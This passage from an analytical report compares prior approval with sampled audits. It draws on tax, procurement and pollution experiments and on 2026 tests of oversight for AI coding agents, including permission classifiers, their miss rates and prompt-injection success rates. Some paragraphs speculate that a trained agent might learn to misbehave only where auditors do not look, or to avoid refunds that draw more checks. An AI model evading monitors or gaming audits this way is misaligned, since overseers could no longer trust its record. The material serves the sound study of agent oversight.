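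Audits could change an agent's behaviour through training. Suppose a developer gives the agent a reward of 1 for each completed task and a penalty when an auditor finds that the action was bad. The audit described earlier finds 4.5% of bad actions, so the agent collects the reward for the other 95.5%. The penalty must therefore exceed 0.955/0.045, or about 21, to make the average reward for bad actions negative. The developer can set a penalty that high because the agent can't go bankrupt. However, each harmless action that an auditor wrongly marked as bad would then cancel the reward from about 21 completed tasks, which might teach the agent to refuse legitimate refunds.

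This example is a conjecture about how training would work, and it resembles Becker's formula only in its arithmetic. An agent could learn from penalties without anticipating an audit, in which case the audit would correct it but not deter it in the ordinary sense. Because the penalty applies only to bad actions that auditors recognise, the agent might also learn to avoid those and keep the ones auditors miss, a problem familiar from tax evasion.

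An agent might also act more carefully if its instructions lead it to expect an audit, perhaps because people in the texts it learned from are more careful when someone is watching. That too is conjecture. It is unclear what would count as a penalty for an agent that owns nothing and may not remember the last customer. The ability to respond strategically to a threat of inspection, which would make deterrence possible, might also let an agent work out which actions auditors are likely to read and misbehave in the others. Audit results would then be less trustworthy.

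If the agent doesn't respond to the threat of an audit, the company has less reason to commit to a fixed audit rate. It can test the agent before release, measure how often it errs, and set the rate accordingly. In the terms of *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, the agent has moved first. The company would still need some random audits to notice if the agent's behaviour changed.

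The retailer's 5% audit cost far more than it recovered, but deterrence could in principle justify it. To pay for itself, the audit would have to prevent nearly half of the wrong refunds. That seems possible if most of them come from customers making false claims, but unlikely if they come from the agent misreading orders.

An experiment could separate the effect of the agent's expectations from other effects. Researchers could give copies of one model the same tasks and tell some copies that auditors will read none of their actions, others 5% and others all, without using any of the results for training. Every copy should receive the same statement of the rules, because a mention of auditing may remind the agent what the rules are. If the share of bad plans falls as the announced audit rate rises, the agent is responding to the prospect of an audit.

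## Randomized experiments on audits of taxpayers and public spending

Tax offices have already tried something like this experiment on people. They warned a randomly chosen group of taxpayers that an audit was coming, left others alone, and compared what the two groups declared. Because the warnings were assigned at random, researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the warning. A comparison of ordinary audited and unaudited taxpayers would also reflect whatever made the office suspicious of the people it audited.

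### The Minnesota letters

In January 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to say that it would examine their 1994 state and federal returns, and might examine earlier years if it found irregularities. A control group twice that size received no letter. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman 1996) compared how much the two groups' income and tax had changed since the previous year. The taxpayers knew about the examination when they filed, so any difference between the groups reflects the effect of expecting an audit.

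The department had oversampled people with very low or very high incomes and people with business or farm income. Coleman therefore reported the results for low and middle incomes (up to $100,000) twice, once for the sample and once reweighted to match the state's taxpayers. The ranges below are based on his standard errors.

| Measure, for low and middle incomes | Average extra state tax | 95% confidence interval |
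|---|---|---|
| Change since 1993, sample as drawn | $87 | $16 to $158 |
| Change since 1993, reweighted | $41 | −$6 to $88 |
| Balance due at filing, reweighted | $51 | $16 to $86 |

The balance due is a steadier measure because it already allows for the tax people paid during the year as their incomes rose or fell. By this measure, the letter had a modest effect on low- and middle-income taxpayers, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Those who had business or farm income and also paid tax in instalments paid $186 more, almost 10% of their tax, and the rest paid $36 more. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (2001), in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, analysed the same experiment and found no statistically significant effect among people who neither had such income nor paid in instalments.

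The threat of an examination probably mattered more than simply getting a letter from the tax office, because the department also wrote to 3,448 taxpayers offering extra help with their forms, and that letter had no net effect on income or tax.

People with incomes above $100,000 reacted differently. Coleman estimates that their tax fell by $288 on average, but the standard error is $2,482, so the true effect could be a large rise or a large fall. A test based on ranks, which a few extreme incomes can't distort, did show a negative effect. Some of these taxpayers still seem to have become more honest, since 21% of those who got the letter declared an addition to their income, compared with 13% of the control group. In an earlier paper, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), Blumenthal and colleagues described a sharp fall in high earners' reported income. They suggested treating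 an audit as a negotiation, in which a taxpayer who expects to bargain has a reason to open with a low figure.

### Income that someone else reports

A much larger experiment in Denmark helps explain why opportunity matters so much. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied more than 40,000 tax filers. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half.

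The auditors found that people had hidden 0.3% of the income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reports to the tax office. They had hidden 37% of the income that only they report. Suppose a group of taxpayers earns 1,000 kroner, divided as in the whole sample:

| | Third-party reported | Self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 950 kroner | 50 kroner |
| Share hidden | 0.3% | 37% |
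| Amount hidden | about 3 kroner | about 18 kroner |

Self-reported income is a twentieth of total income but accounted for 87% of the detected evasion, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from NBER, the American economic research organisation.

The tax office can compare each employer's report with the employee's return by computer, so an employee who leaves out part of her wages will almost certainly be caught, even if auditors open only one return in a hundred. In the deterrence model, her chance of detection is already close to 100%, and the prospect of an audit can barely raise it. For a plumber paid in cash, an audit may be the only check. Choosing returns at random makes the two evasion rates reliable, but people choose their own work, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the people in each kind of work.

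The retailer also has third-party reports, such as carriers' delivery records. Software can check these against every refund for a parcel that a customer says never arrived, at almost no cost, so auditors would add little there. They would be more useful on refunds supported only by the customer's word or the agent's own account.

### Expecting an audit and having had one

The year after the Danish audits, the researchers drew people at random from both the audited and unaudited halves and told them in advance that the chance of an audit of their next return was zero, 50% or 100%. This separates the effect of a past audit from the effect of a threatened one, which ordinary tax data mix together. Researchers can measure the first by comparing audited and unaudited people who received no threat, and the second by comparing threatened and unthreatened people who had not recently been audited.

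People declared more self-reported income after an audit and also after a letter threatening one. The letter had a larger effect when it said an audit was certain than when it put the chance at 50%. Kleven and colleagues take the effect of audits to mean that people who have been through one think detection is more likely next time. But some may simply have learned from the auditor that a kind of income was taxable, which they couldn't have learned from a letter that gave only the probability of an audit.

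How much an audit finds can also affect later compliance. In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied the share of undeclared income that auditors found in a laboratory experiment. Participants complied more after effective audits and less after ineffective ones. An auditor who misses the fault in a file may persuade its author that hiding things is safe, which would make a low detection rate worse than the cost formulas imply. However, laboratory participants play for small sums, and real taxpayers often don't know what an auditor missed.

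### Village roads in Indonesia

Researchers can check public spending by measuring what it bought, which they can't do with tax returns. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost from its materials and labour, and Olken compared that estimate with the village's official accounts. He called the difference "missing expenditure".

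Village road projects normally had a 4% chance of a central government audit. In randomly chosen villages, the government announced that the chance would be 100%, and missing expenditure fell by about eight percentage points. This means that about $8 more of every $100 a village claimed to have spent went into the road. Olken calculated that this gain was worth more than the audits cost.

In villages with the usual risk, a little over a quarter of the money was missing, so guaranteeing an audit reduced the loss by roughly three-tenths. An official who is certain to be audited can still hope that the auditor won't recognise the theft, or that nobody will punish it. Olken also found that project officials' relatives were more likely to get jobs on the audited roads, a kind of favouritism that leaves less of a trace in the accounts than inflated gravel prices.

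In a second part of the experiment, some of the 608 villages distributed invitations to meetings where officials had to account for the money, and some also handed out anonymous comment forms, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials on poverty. These measures reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, presumably because villagers notice when they are underpaid, while a road that is short of stone harms nobody in particular. Similarly, a retailer's customers will complain about a refund that is too small but not about one that is too large.

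The effect of auditing a small sample is less certain. If the effect rose evenly with the audit rate, auditing 5% instead of none would reduce missing expenditure by about 0.4 percentage points. But Olken tested only 4% and 100%, so the effect could rise much faster than that between zero and 5%, or hardly at all. Minnesota promised an examination in its letters, and Denmark threatened audit rates of 50% and 100%, so neither experiment shows the effect of a low rate.

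### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's program is closer to a sampled audit. Since 2003, its federal audit office has chosen municipalities by lottery and examined how they spent federal money. Auditors inspect the accounts and completed public works, then publish a report online and give it to the media, according to *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations*, a policy brief from EGAP, a network of political scientists. By July 2005, the office had audited 669 municipalities.

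Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the fact that the lottery sometimes picks the same municipality twice. Researchers can compare municipalities picked for the second time with those picked for the first, which differ mainly in whether an earlier draw happened to select them. Varella (2020), in *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, gives the 2018 study's sample as 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, which implies 292 repeat audits.

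Brazilian municipalities with a past audit had 8% less corruption and were 20% more likely to face legal action afterwards. The 8% is relative to the existing level of corruption, so 100 corrupt acts would become 92. Olken's eight percentage points are a share of all spending, which makes his reduction much larger. The treatments also differ. Every Brazilian municipality faced the audit lottery, so Avis and colleagues measured the additional effect of being audited, and their figure excludes the deterrent effect of the lottery itself.

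They also fitted a model of politicians' choices to the data, and attributed most of the reduction to greater fear of legal and other non-electoral penalties. If that is right, a past audit works largely by changing what politicians expect from the next one. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that audits had much less effect on the officials who work under politicians. The only short-run improvement was in management practices in highly corrupt municipalities, and it lasted four years. They found this surprising because the law provides for severe penalties for corrupt officials, though penalties that are rarely enforced add little to the F in Becker's formula.

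The retailer's 5% audit had to prevent nearly half of the wrong refunds to pay for itself. In Indonesia, audits that were certain to happen prevented about three-tenths of the loss, and in Brazil, a past audit prevented 8%. Neither figure is close to half, although a retailer's customers may be easier to deter than village officials. Road audits also have an advantage over refund audits, because one visit checks the spending on a whole road, while reading one refund checks only $50.

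### Weakening prior approval in Pakistan

All of these experiments vary the audit, but another experiment, in Punjab, Pakistan, varied prior approval. Government offices there buy their own supplies, but an accounting office has to check the paperwork before approving payment. This check is a pre-audit of the kind INTOSAI described.

For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) worked with the provincial government and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. They randomly assigned the officers to four groups, which got more autonomy, the offer of a bonus for good performance, both, or neither. Officers with autonomy received petty cash they could spend without approval, and for other purchases the accounting office could demand only the documents on a fixed list. The researchers compared prices for standard goods such as stationery, recording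 the features of each item so that a low price for a poor product would not count as a saving.

Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality. The bonus had little effect on average. The 9% already accounts for any overpayments that officers with more freedom may have made to their friends. For these goods, strict approval therefore cost the government more through higher prices than it saved by preventing overcharging.

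The result depended on how much the approving office delayed, which Bandiera and colleagues measured by how many approvals each district's office left until the end of the financial year. Autonomy lowered prices most where the office tended to delay, probably in part because suppliers who expect to wait months for their money charge more or don't bid. Where the office approved payments promptly, autonomy had little effect on prices, but the bonus lowered them. Officers with autonomy also spent more time on purchasing, but this led to lower prices only where the office had been causing delays.

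One possible explanation is that an officer can't buy well while someone else holds up the payment, however much he wants the bonus, and that his own motives matter more once payments move. But the experiment did not randomize which districts had slow offices, and slow districts may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the 9% result.

In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a general-audience article on the study, the researchers conclude that elaborate pre-audit is probably doing more harm than good in many places. They suggest combining greater autonomy with rigorous post-audit. Their experiment supports greater autonomy for small, standard purchases, but it didn't vary the post-audit, so it can't show how much the post-audit contributed or how rigorous it needs to be.

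The cash float also limited how much an officer could spend before anyone checked, much like the payment cap on an agent. The 9% is not a reliable guide to hospital buildings, where one bad contract can cost more than years of stationery, or to an AI reviewer that answers in seconds. The finding that d, the cost of delay, varies enormously between approvers does carry over. A company can measure d in its own queue, and should include the work that people put off or never propose because they expect to wait.

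### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit deters violations only if the auditor reports accurately. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

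A two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures were accurate. Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants in this group then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations.

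The second result matters more for deterrence, because plants polluted less once the audits became honest, even though the law, the pollution limits and the number of audits stayed the same. The researchers changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the repeat measurements together, so nobody can say which of these changes caused the improvement.

A company that pays a developer to supply both an agent and its evaluator is in a similar position to the old Gujarat factories, because the developer may want the agent to score well even though the evaluator itself has no interest in a fee. The company can easily copy the repeat measurements by having a second reviewer re-read a random sample of the actions that the first one passed. It then learns how many bad actions the first reviewer missed and can estimate s2, the detection rate used in most of the earlier formulas, but only for errors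 that the second reviewer can recognise.

### Avoiding the procedure with the most checks

Audits can push people in the wrong direction even when the auditors are honest. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) examines public purchasing in Chile, where officials can often choose between holding an auction and giving a contract directly to one supplier. The study uses a regression discontinuity, not a randomized experiment. It compares public bodies just above a cut-off for being chosen for an audit with those just below it. The comparison is convincing if bodies near the cut-off are otherwise alike, but it provides little evidence about those far from it.

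After an audit, public bodies held fewer auctions. Fewer suppliers competed, and more contracts went to small and local firms and to existing suppliers. The Cato Institute's *Can Audits Backfire?* points out that these changes go against the aims of the rules the audits are meant to enforce.

The audit protocol explains this. An auction has more steps than a direct purchase, so auditors have more to check. They made more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts and found twice as many infractions. In a 2023 version of the study, Gerardino and colleagues add that purchasing officers regard the consequences of an infraction as severe.

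Suppose auditors find a fault in one check out of 20. An auction with 40 checks will produce two faults on average and a direct purchase with 20 checks will produce one, even if the official was equally careful with both. An official who wants a clean record will avoid auctions.

An AI agent could change its behavior in the same way if its developer trained it on audit findings. If auditors make eight checks on each refund and two on each store credit, an agent penalized for every fault might learn to offer credit to customers who are owed money. This is a conjecture, but it suggests an easy precaution. Auditors can count faults per check, which would give auctions and direct purchases the same score in the earlier example. They can also weight each fault by the harm it does.

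J-PAL's *Improving Public Procurement* describes a randomized project in Chile that comes closest to comparing early and late scrutiny. In 2015 the audit agency sent letters to randomly chosen public bodies, announcing audits of either how they awarded contracts or how suppliers carried them out. The description was written before the results were available. The project would not compare prior approval with a sampled audit, because both letters announce audits and neither lets anyone block a contract. Experiments that randomly assign the same kind of payment to prior approval or a later audit are hard to find, even among studies from 2025 and 2026. A later section covers a closer comparison from American health insurance, though it lacks random assignment.

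### From people to automated systems

The people in these experiments could choose how to behave and had something to lose, and they responded most where they could hide something. Some people who deal with an AI agent are in the same position. Customers who make false claims resemble the Minnesota taxpayers, and the retailer could repeat that experiment by showing a random half of claimants a notice that it checks claims. Managers who decide how carefully to test an agent resemble the Gujarat factories. The field evidence gives a reason to expect that audits would deter both groups to some extent, but it doesn't show how much a 5% audit rate would deter them.

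Part of a past audit's effect on people comes from learning the rules. That part can carry over to an AI agent, because engineers can correct the agent's instructions or training after an audit. Whether the threat of an audit would also change the agent's behavior is an open question that experiments on people can't settle.

An experiment that tells copies of an agent to expect different audit rates would need a measure of harm that is independent of the audits, as the road engineers' work was in Olken's study. For example, it could use a simulated shop in which the researchers know which customers were owed a refund. Without such a measure, the researchers could see fewer errors in the audits and conclude that the agent had improved, when the errors had only moved to where the auditors don't look.

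## Controlled tests of approval and after-the-fact review on AI agents

Most experiments on checking AI agents use coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Researchers can plant a dangerous command or a damaging tool in these experiments, so they know how much a reviewer missed. Nearly all of the 2026 tests cover checks on every command rather than on a sample.

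### A planted command in a thousand sessions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its users for permission before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode an AI classifier checks commands before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study comparing the classifier with people.

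A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

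| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have helped very little. The testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Both checks missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. This is the positive covariance in Ghanem's formula, here between a person's errors and a machine's.

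Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In the earlier cost example, that fall raises the break-even harm, above which approval is cheaper than a 5% audit, from about $5,500 to about $96,000. Auditors may tire too, though they read only a twentieth as much. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized where in the session the dangerous prompt appeared, so part of the fall could reflect differences between testers with short and long sessions.

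Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a change it wanted to make. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they had none of their own projects at risk. Developers working on their own database might read more carefully, or they might have learned over months to approve without reading. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

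People did much better in a smaller randomised study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who decided on each action as it came up blocked about 60% of the actions that overstepped the agent's task, approving 96 of 238. Each participant saw only seven such actions, but the short session can't explain the whole gap with Anthropic's testers, who blocked only 17% even at the start. In an analysis of the first 94 participants, those who had written permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points). A retailer that approves a refund rule once instead of reading each refund may therefore miss more improper refunds.

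### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, because users see a plan once, in ordinary language, but can see hundreds of permission prompts a day.

However, users may turn down a harmless plan because they prefer another design or have just remembered a requirement, so the 39% of plans that were rejected probably weren't all harmful.

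Nor does a high approval rate prove that people aren't paying attention. In the symbols used earlier, the share of plans that a reviewer rejects is

rejection rate = p × s1 + (1 − p) × w

Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 30 and so approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% of prompts at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the dangerous ones. The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because they measure s1 directly.

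Approving a plan also can't replace approving the commands that carry it out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later step. The retailer's supervisor could approve "refund this week's damaged orders" and never see the agent enter a refund of $500 instead of $50.

### Why one classifier has so many miss rates

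Published miss rates for auto mode's classifier range from under 6% to 81%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two of the lower figures. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the two highest.

| Test set | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |
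| 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what an employee had asked for | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, counting only actions the classifier saw | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, counting all actions | 81.0% |

Much of the difference comes from what the classifier has to judge in each test set. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the scale or the risk was not. The classifier therefore has to decide how much the user has authorised, which is where it is weakest. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. On Ji and colleagues' requests, it blocked about 30% of the harmful actions it checked and 32% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

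The last two rows differ because auto mode's rules let some kinds of action through without a classifier check. Such actions made up 36.8% of the 253 actions in the test. A company measuring s1 for its whole approval system has to count them, because a harmful action does the same harm whether a reviewer misjudges it or never sees it.

The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier also changed over time, and its miss rate in Apollo's tests was 12% before Anthropic strengthened it.

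Anthropic could lower the miss rate by accepting more false blocks. The classifier has two stages, a quick filter that tends to block and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the real harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage raised the misses to 17% and cut the false blocks to 0.4%. Under the earlier assumptions that each false block costs $10 and one action in 100 is bad, the second stage saves money only if a bad action costs less than about $770. The retailer would therefore do better with both stages for $50 refunds and the filter alone for deletions.

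A gate can also appear effective because the agent rarely does anything that needs stopping. Trajectory Labs tested agents for Anthropic with 72 scenarios of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran with no permission checks at all, so auto mode's classifier explains little of that result. GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, was more vulnerable without a gate. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

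### Running a command before approving it

The text of a command may not reveal what it will do. If the retailer's agent proposes to run a script called "monthly clean-up", the script might delete temporary files or customer accounts. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, present a system called CAPER that shows the reviewer the effects before deciding:

1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the workspace, which sits in a sealed sandbox without network access.
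2. It runs the command there, records what happens and holds the output back from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, reads of passwords and similar events.
4. A separate AI model compares these effects with what the user asked for.
5. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

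In one test, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

CAPER is a form of prior approval that gives the reviewer evidence normally available only to an auditor. It works for actions that software can rehearse. Payments and emails take effect outside the sandbox, so CAPER can show only that the agent tried to send them.

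Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two sets of tasks. One came from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which puts agents into realistic software projects and judges each run by its commands and the state it leaves behind. Some projects contain malicious instructions, some offer a tempting but risky shortcut, and some contain a warning that makes a reasonable request unsafe. On the SABER tasks that use only commands, the agent did harm in 19.7% without approval and in 6.7% with CAPER.

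Part of that improvement came from the agent acting less often. The share of tasks it completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%, while the share it declined or paused to ask about rose from 9.1% to 19.1%.

The other set, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The harm rate fell from 71.6% without approval to 7.8% with CAPER, which blocked one of the 102 safe twins. The agent safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks with CAPER, compared with 17.6% without approval.

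Wu and colleagues built YoloFS-Ext themselves, and all its harms are file changes of the kind that CAPER reports. They also corrected SABER's scoring rules, but CAPER still reduced harm from 22.9% to 9.0% under the original rules. Absolute harm rates depend heavily on the agent. Hu and colleagues found that even the best of 13 models did harm in more than 54% of tasks.

The effects report helped mostly by preventing false blocks. Without it, the same reviewing model let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With a weaker reviewing model, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the model sometimes misjudged the evidence, and harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

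CAPER's reviews cost about 1.4 cents a task and typically took three seconds per command, so false blocks would again be the retailer's main expense, at about 10 cents a plan.

### Leaving the agent to undo its own mistakes

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a system that keeps an agent's file changes in a staging area. After each command, the agent sees what changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to make them permanent. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a protected file.

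In Zhong and colleagues' own test of 11 tasks that did hidden damage, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task, and YoloFS left the changes for the user to reject.

Wu and colleagues tested a version that blocked nothing and judged the result before any user review. Their figures therefore measure how well an agent checks its own work after each command, and understate the protection the complete system could give.

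| Check | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode with a substitute classifier model | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS without user review | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

On YoloFS-Ext, the agent went back to a snapshot in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks in which it never went back, 33 ended in harm. Recovery nearly always worked when the agent tried it, so the problem was the agent's failure to recognise when something had gone wrong.

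On SABER, YoloFS did slightly worse than no approval at all. The published percentages imply 123 harmful outcomes in 580 tasks with YoloFS and 114 without approval. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to credentials, which nobody can take back once the agent has sent them. That is true of credentials, but the data don't show that it explains the difference. Each system ran each task only once, and the 95% intervals mostly overlap (18.1–24.7% with YoloFS and 16.6–23.1% without approval).

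The breakdown by type of harm also fits the explanation poorly. YoloFS did slightly better on information leaks, where it should have done worse if leaked credentials were the cause.

| Type of harm | No approval | YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| Information leaks | 27.2% | 23.9% |
| Unwanted network traffic | 9.6% | 19.2% |
| Destruction of files | 14.9% | 27.7% |

The increase in network traffic could fit the credential explanation, but it was only five tasks. File destruction increased by six tasks, even though YoloFS can restore files. Another possible cause is the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. YoloFS ran inside Claude Code, while the agent without approval ran in SABER's own harness. Wu and colleagues report no run of Claude Code without approval, which would be needed to separate the effect of the harness from that of approval.

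They also conclude that the judgement must come from outside the agent, before the changes become permanent. Inside Claude Code, CAPER clearly beat YoloFS, with 6.9% harm against 35.3% on YoloFS-Ext. But the systems differ both in when the review happens and in who does it, so the result can't show how much timing matters. On YoloFS-Ext, where the agent could still undo every change, the independent reviewer probably mattered more than the timing. Having an outside model review each command after it runs, with the power to undo it, would test this.

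### What reviewers can learn from the record

An auditor who reads an agent's log has to pick out the few decisions that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on this task. One part of the benchmark uses 100 real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1, at identifying that decision from the raw record. Software that grouped related evidence raised the scores of seven of the eight models, but the best score was still only 0.52.

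These scores give little reason to assume that an automated auditor would reach the 90% used in the earlier cost example, though they aren't detection rates. The sessions also include only decisions that a user noticed. For another part of the benchmark, Sun and colleagues planted 500 changes that altered what programs did but passed the programs' existing tests, so an auditor who relied on those tests would have found none of them.

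A company might also use its audit log to predict how much harm prior approval would have prevented. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is possible if the proposed gate would end a session at the first refusal and the log records when the harm happened. Without the timing, the company can't tell whether the harm came before the refusal, and in the paper's tests the upper bound on the harm rate rose by a factor of up to 2.5.

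If a gate refuses an action and lets the agent try something else, logs of sessions run without the gate can't show what the agent would have tried next. In one experiment, 7,200 logged sessions were not enough to decide whether either of two such gates was acceptable. Zhao and colleagues then saved the state of each session at the point where the gate would have intervened, and reran only those sessions. They reached the same decisions as live tests did, but used half as many calls to the agent.

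Their predictions failed when the agent's instructions mentioned the gate. This suggests that telling an agent about a check can change its behavior, which is relevant to the open question of whether audits could deter an agent. But the test used a gate that could refuse actions, not an audit.

### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned the same agent workload to prior approval or to a sampled audit. The permission-policy study comes closest. It randomly assigned people to different ways of controlling an agent, but all of those controls applied before the agent acted. YoloFS reviews actions afterwards, but it reviews every command within moments. These experiments therefore provide much evidence about s1 but almost none about the effect of the sampling fraction q or of a detection lag of days.

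Such a trial would have to assign whole streams of work to either approval or audit, because assigning single actions would miss what an audit gains by exposing a class of errors. Researchers would also have to keep other kinds of oversight equal. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers also set limits in advance, plan jointly with the agent and watch it work. People who know that nobody will approve the plans might therefore write stricter instructions.

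The streams would have to be long. If one action in 100 is bad and all the bad actions have the same cause, a 5% audit that detects 90% of the bad actions it samples would catch the first one after about 2,200 actions on average. A person who spends two minutes on each plan would need 74 hours to approve the same stream in advance, and the trial would need many such streams.

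## Natural experiments in health insurance: prior authorization and retrospective review

American health insurers check some treatments before they happen and others afterwards. When the rules change in some places but not others, researchers can compare those places, which is the closest substitute for the missing trial. Several such studies concern Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people.

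### Three points at which an insurer can check

An insurer can require prior approval, which insurers call *prior authorization*, before it agrees to cover a treatment. It can let the treatment go ahead and review the claim before paying. Or it can pay first, check later, and take the money back if the treatment was unnecessary. Insurers call this last check *retrospective utilization review*.

| When the insurer checks | Who suffers if it wrongly refuses | Who suffers if it wrongly accepts |
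|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | The patient, who waits, goes without or pays | The insurer, and the patient if the treatment does harm |
| After treatment, before payment | The provider, who has worked unpaid, or the patient, who may get the bill | The insurer |
| After payment | The provider, who has to return money it had earned | The insurer |

The two later checks settle only who pays.

In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) explain that insurers mostly use prior authorization for separate items, such as a drug or a scan. A hospital stay consists of many services, and asking permission for some of them would interrupt the treatment, so insurers tend to review stays afterwards. An AI agent's supervisor faces the same difficulty with a long plan whose steps depend on each other.

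### Ambulance rides to dialysis

Patients whose kidneys have failed typically visit a dialysis centre three times a week to have a machine clean their blood. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient cannot travel safely any other way, for example because they are bedridden. Until 2014, ambulance companies billed Medicare first and proved the need only if Medicare asked. Prosecutors accused some companies of paying patients to ride. Between 2003 and 2014, the number of rides more than tripled, while the number of patients grew by 54%.

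In December 2014, Medicare began requiring prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. Five more states and the District of Columbia followed in January 2016. In *Ambulance Taxis*, Eliason, League and colleagues (2025) compared changes in these places with changes over the same months in places without the rule. This comparison removes the effects of national trends and lasting regional differences, but it would mislead if rides in the early states had been about to fall anyway. That seems unlikely, because the fall was immediate and emergency rides, which needed no authorization, did not change.

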